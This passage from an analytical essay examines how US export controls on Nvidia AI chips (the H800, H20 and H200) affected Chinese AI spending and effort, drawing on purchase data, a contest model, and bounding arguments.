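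Stockpiling makes a year's chip purchases a poor guide to that year's demand. Former officials told CSIS that Washington knew by December 2022 that H800 sales were undermining its policy, and Chinese buyers could probably guess that a ban was coming. A company that needs 10,000 chips a year and expects a ban after twelve months might buy 20,000 in the first year and none in the second. Its purchases would look like escalation followed by discouragement, even though it installs 10,000 chips each year as planned.

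The H20 ban of April 2025 was probably harder to predict, but it lasted only about three months. A data centre takes longer than that to plan and build, so companies had little time to change their plans. Jin and colleagues note that the licence requirement led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. The charge shows that the requirement stopped sales, but it doesn't show how Chinese companies reacted.

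Chinese purchases show no clear break around the American ban. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million AI chips to China in the first half of 2025, compared with 678,000 a year later, even though the ban covered nearly half of the earlier period. Buyers may have rushed to order before April, or switched to other Nvidia chips. When Washington promised licences again in July, Chinese regulators almost immediately raised security concerns about the H20 and then discouraged companies from buying it. Chinese pressure on buyers replaced the American ban, so there was no period of free access to compare with the ban.

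The H200 permission has lasted longer. Washington announced it in December 2025, and Nvidia did not announce a halt to shipments until November 2026, but few chips reached mainland China in that time. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first approved deliveries came only in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large companies had received about 10,000 each. Financial Express reports that the United States also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country on their way to China. For most of 2026, then, the permission added little to Chinese developers' computing power.

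The permission is more useful as a test of what companies wanted. They ordered about 2 million H200s, which is evidence against discouragement, but the number probably overstates their needs. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, so buyers who expected to receive about a third of their orders had reason to ask for three times what they wanted. Buyers who expected Washington to withdraw the permission would also have ordered more. The tripling of server prices by October is better evidence, though Beijing's own limits helped cause the scarcity that raised them.

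Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments is also hard to interpret. The company announced it on 17 November, one day after the remote-access rule, even though Washington had approved the sales. It had removed Jensen Huang, the best-known supporter of sales to China, as chief executive the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If Chinese developers change their plans in 2027, researchers will not be able to separate the effect of losing the H200 from the effect of losing rented chips abroad.

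### How the controls change the leader

Without the controls, American developers would also have had fewer chips, and they might have felt more or less threatened by Chinese competition. China's reaction to these differences is part of the controls' effect on China.

In the lottery contest, with a prize of 100 and an American cost of 1 per unit, doubling China's cost from 1 to 2 cut its effort from 25 units to 11.1. If chips diverted from China also lower America's cost from 1 to 0.8, China's effort falls a little further, to 10.2, and America's rises from 22.2 to 25.5. Most of the fall in Chinese effort still comes from the higher price of chips in China. But America, the leader, now makes slightly more effort than it did before the controls, whereas at its old cost it would have made less.

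Nvidia's reaction to the remote-access rule suggests that controls still divert computing power to other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for its chips. She had reason to reassure investors, but if she is right, the computing power that Chinese companies lose will go to their competitors and other customers.

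China's response can also change American spending. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50 per cent more that year than in 2024. They had strong reasons to do so regardless of R1. But if the controls helped to push DeepSeek towards efficient models, and R1 made American companies more anxious to stay ahead, then part of the American increase was an indirect effect of the controls. Using American spending to estimate what China would have done without the controls would then make China's actual effort look too low.

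### What can be bounded

Without a good comparison, researchers can still set limits on the effect by stating the least and the most that China might have spent without controls. In an invented example, Chinese AI spending rises from 100 in 2022 to 300 in 2026. If it would have grown by at least 20 per cent a year without controls, roughly the pace in China's 2017 AI plan, it would have reached at least 207. If it would have grown no faster than American spending, which rises fivefold in this example, it would have reached at most 500.

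Under these assumptions, the effect of the controls ranges from an increase in spending of 93 to a decrease of 200, so it is unclear whether they raised or lowered it. Without the controls, growth of about 32 per cent a year would have taken spending to 300, the same level it reached with them. If the boom alone would have produced faster growth than that, the controls reduced spending.

If the controls raised the price of compute by half, the 300 units China spent bought only as much as 200 would have bought without them. Compared with the same limits of 207 and 500 for spending without controls, China lost between 7 and 300 units' worth of compute. The controls would have reduced the compute China got under every assumption in the range, even if they had made it spend more.

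The view that controls made China race harder is right only if, without them, Chinese companies would have kept buying Nvidia chips even as Huawei's improved, and Beijing's support for chipmakers would have stayed close to its earlier trend. If the claim is about China's total effort and not just its chip industry, other Chinese research must also not have lost as many engineers and as much money as the chip industry gained.

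The view that controls hold China back includes a claim about constraint, which requires only that Chinese companies would have bought more computing power at ordinary prices than they obtained from legal imports, smugglers, foreign data centres and domestic makers together. The claim that they also became discouraged requires a further assumption, that with free access to chips they would still have tried less hard than if they had never fallen behind. The H200 orders make this assumption hard to believe, unless most of the orders were exaggerated or meant only for serving existing customers.

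The view that China's course was already set is right if the boom and older plans would have produced about the same effort without the October 2022 controls. On this view, anything China did in response to the ZTE and Huawei restrictions must also count as part of that earlier course. An estimated national effect close to zero would not prove this view, because the controls could have discouraged some developers while making chipmakers try harder, with the two effects cancelling out.
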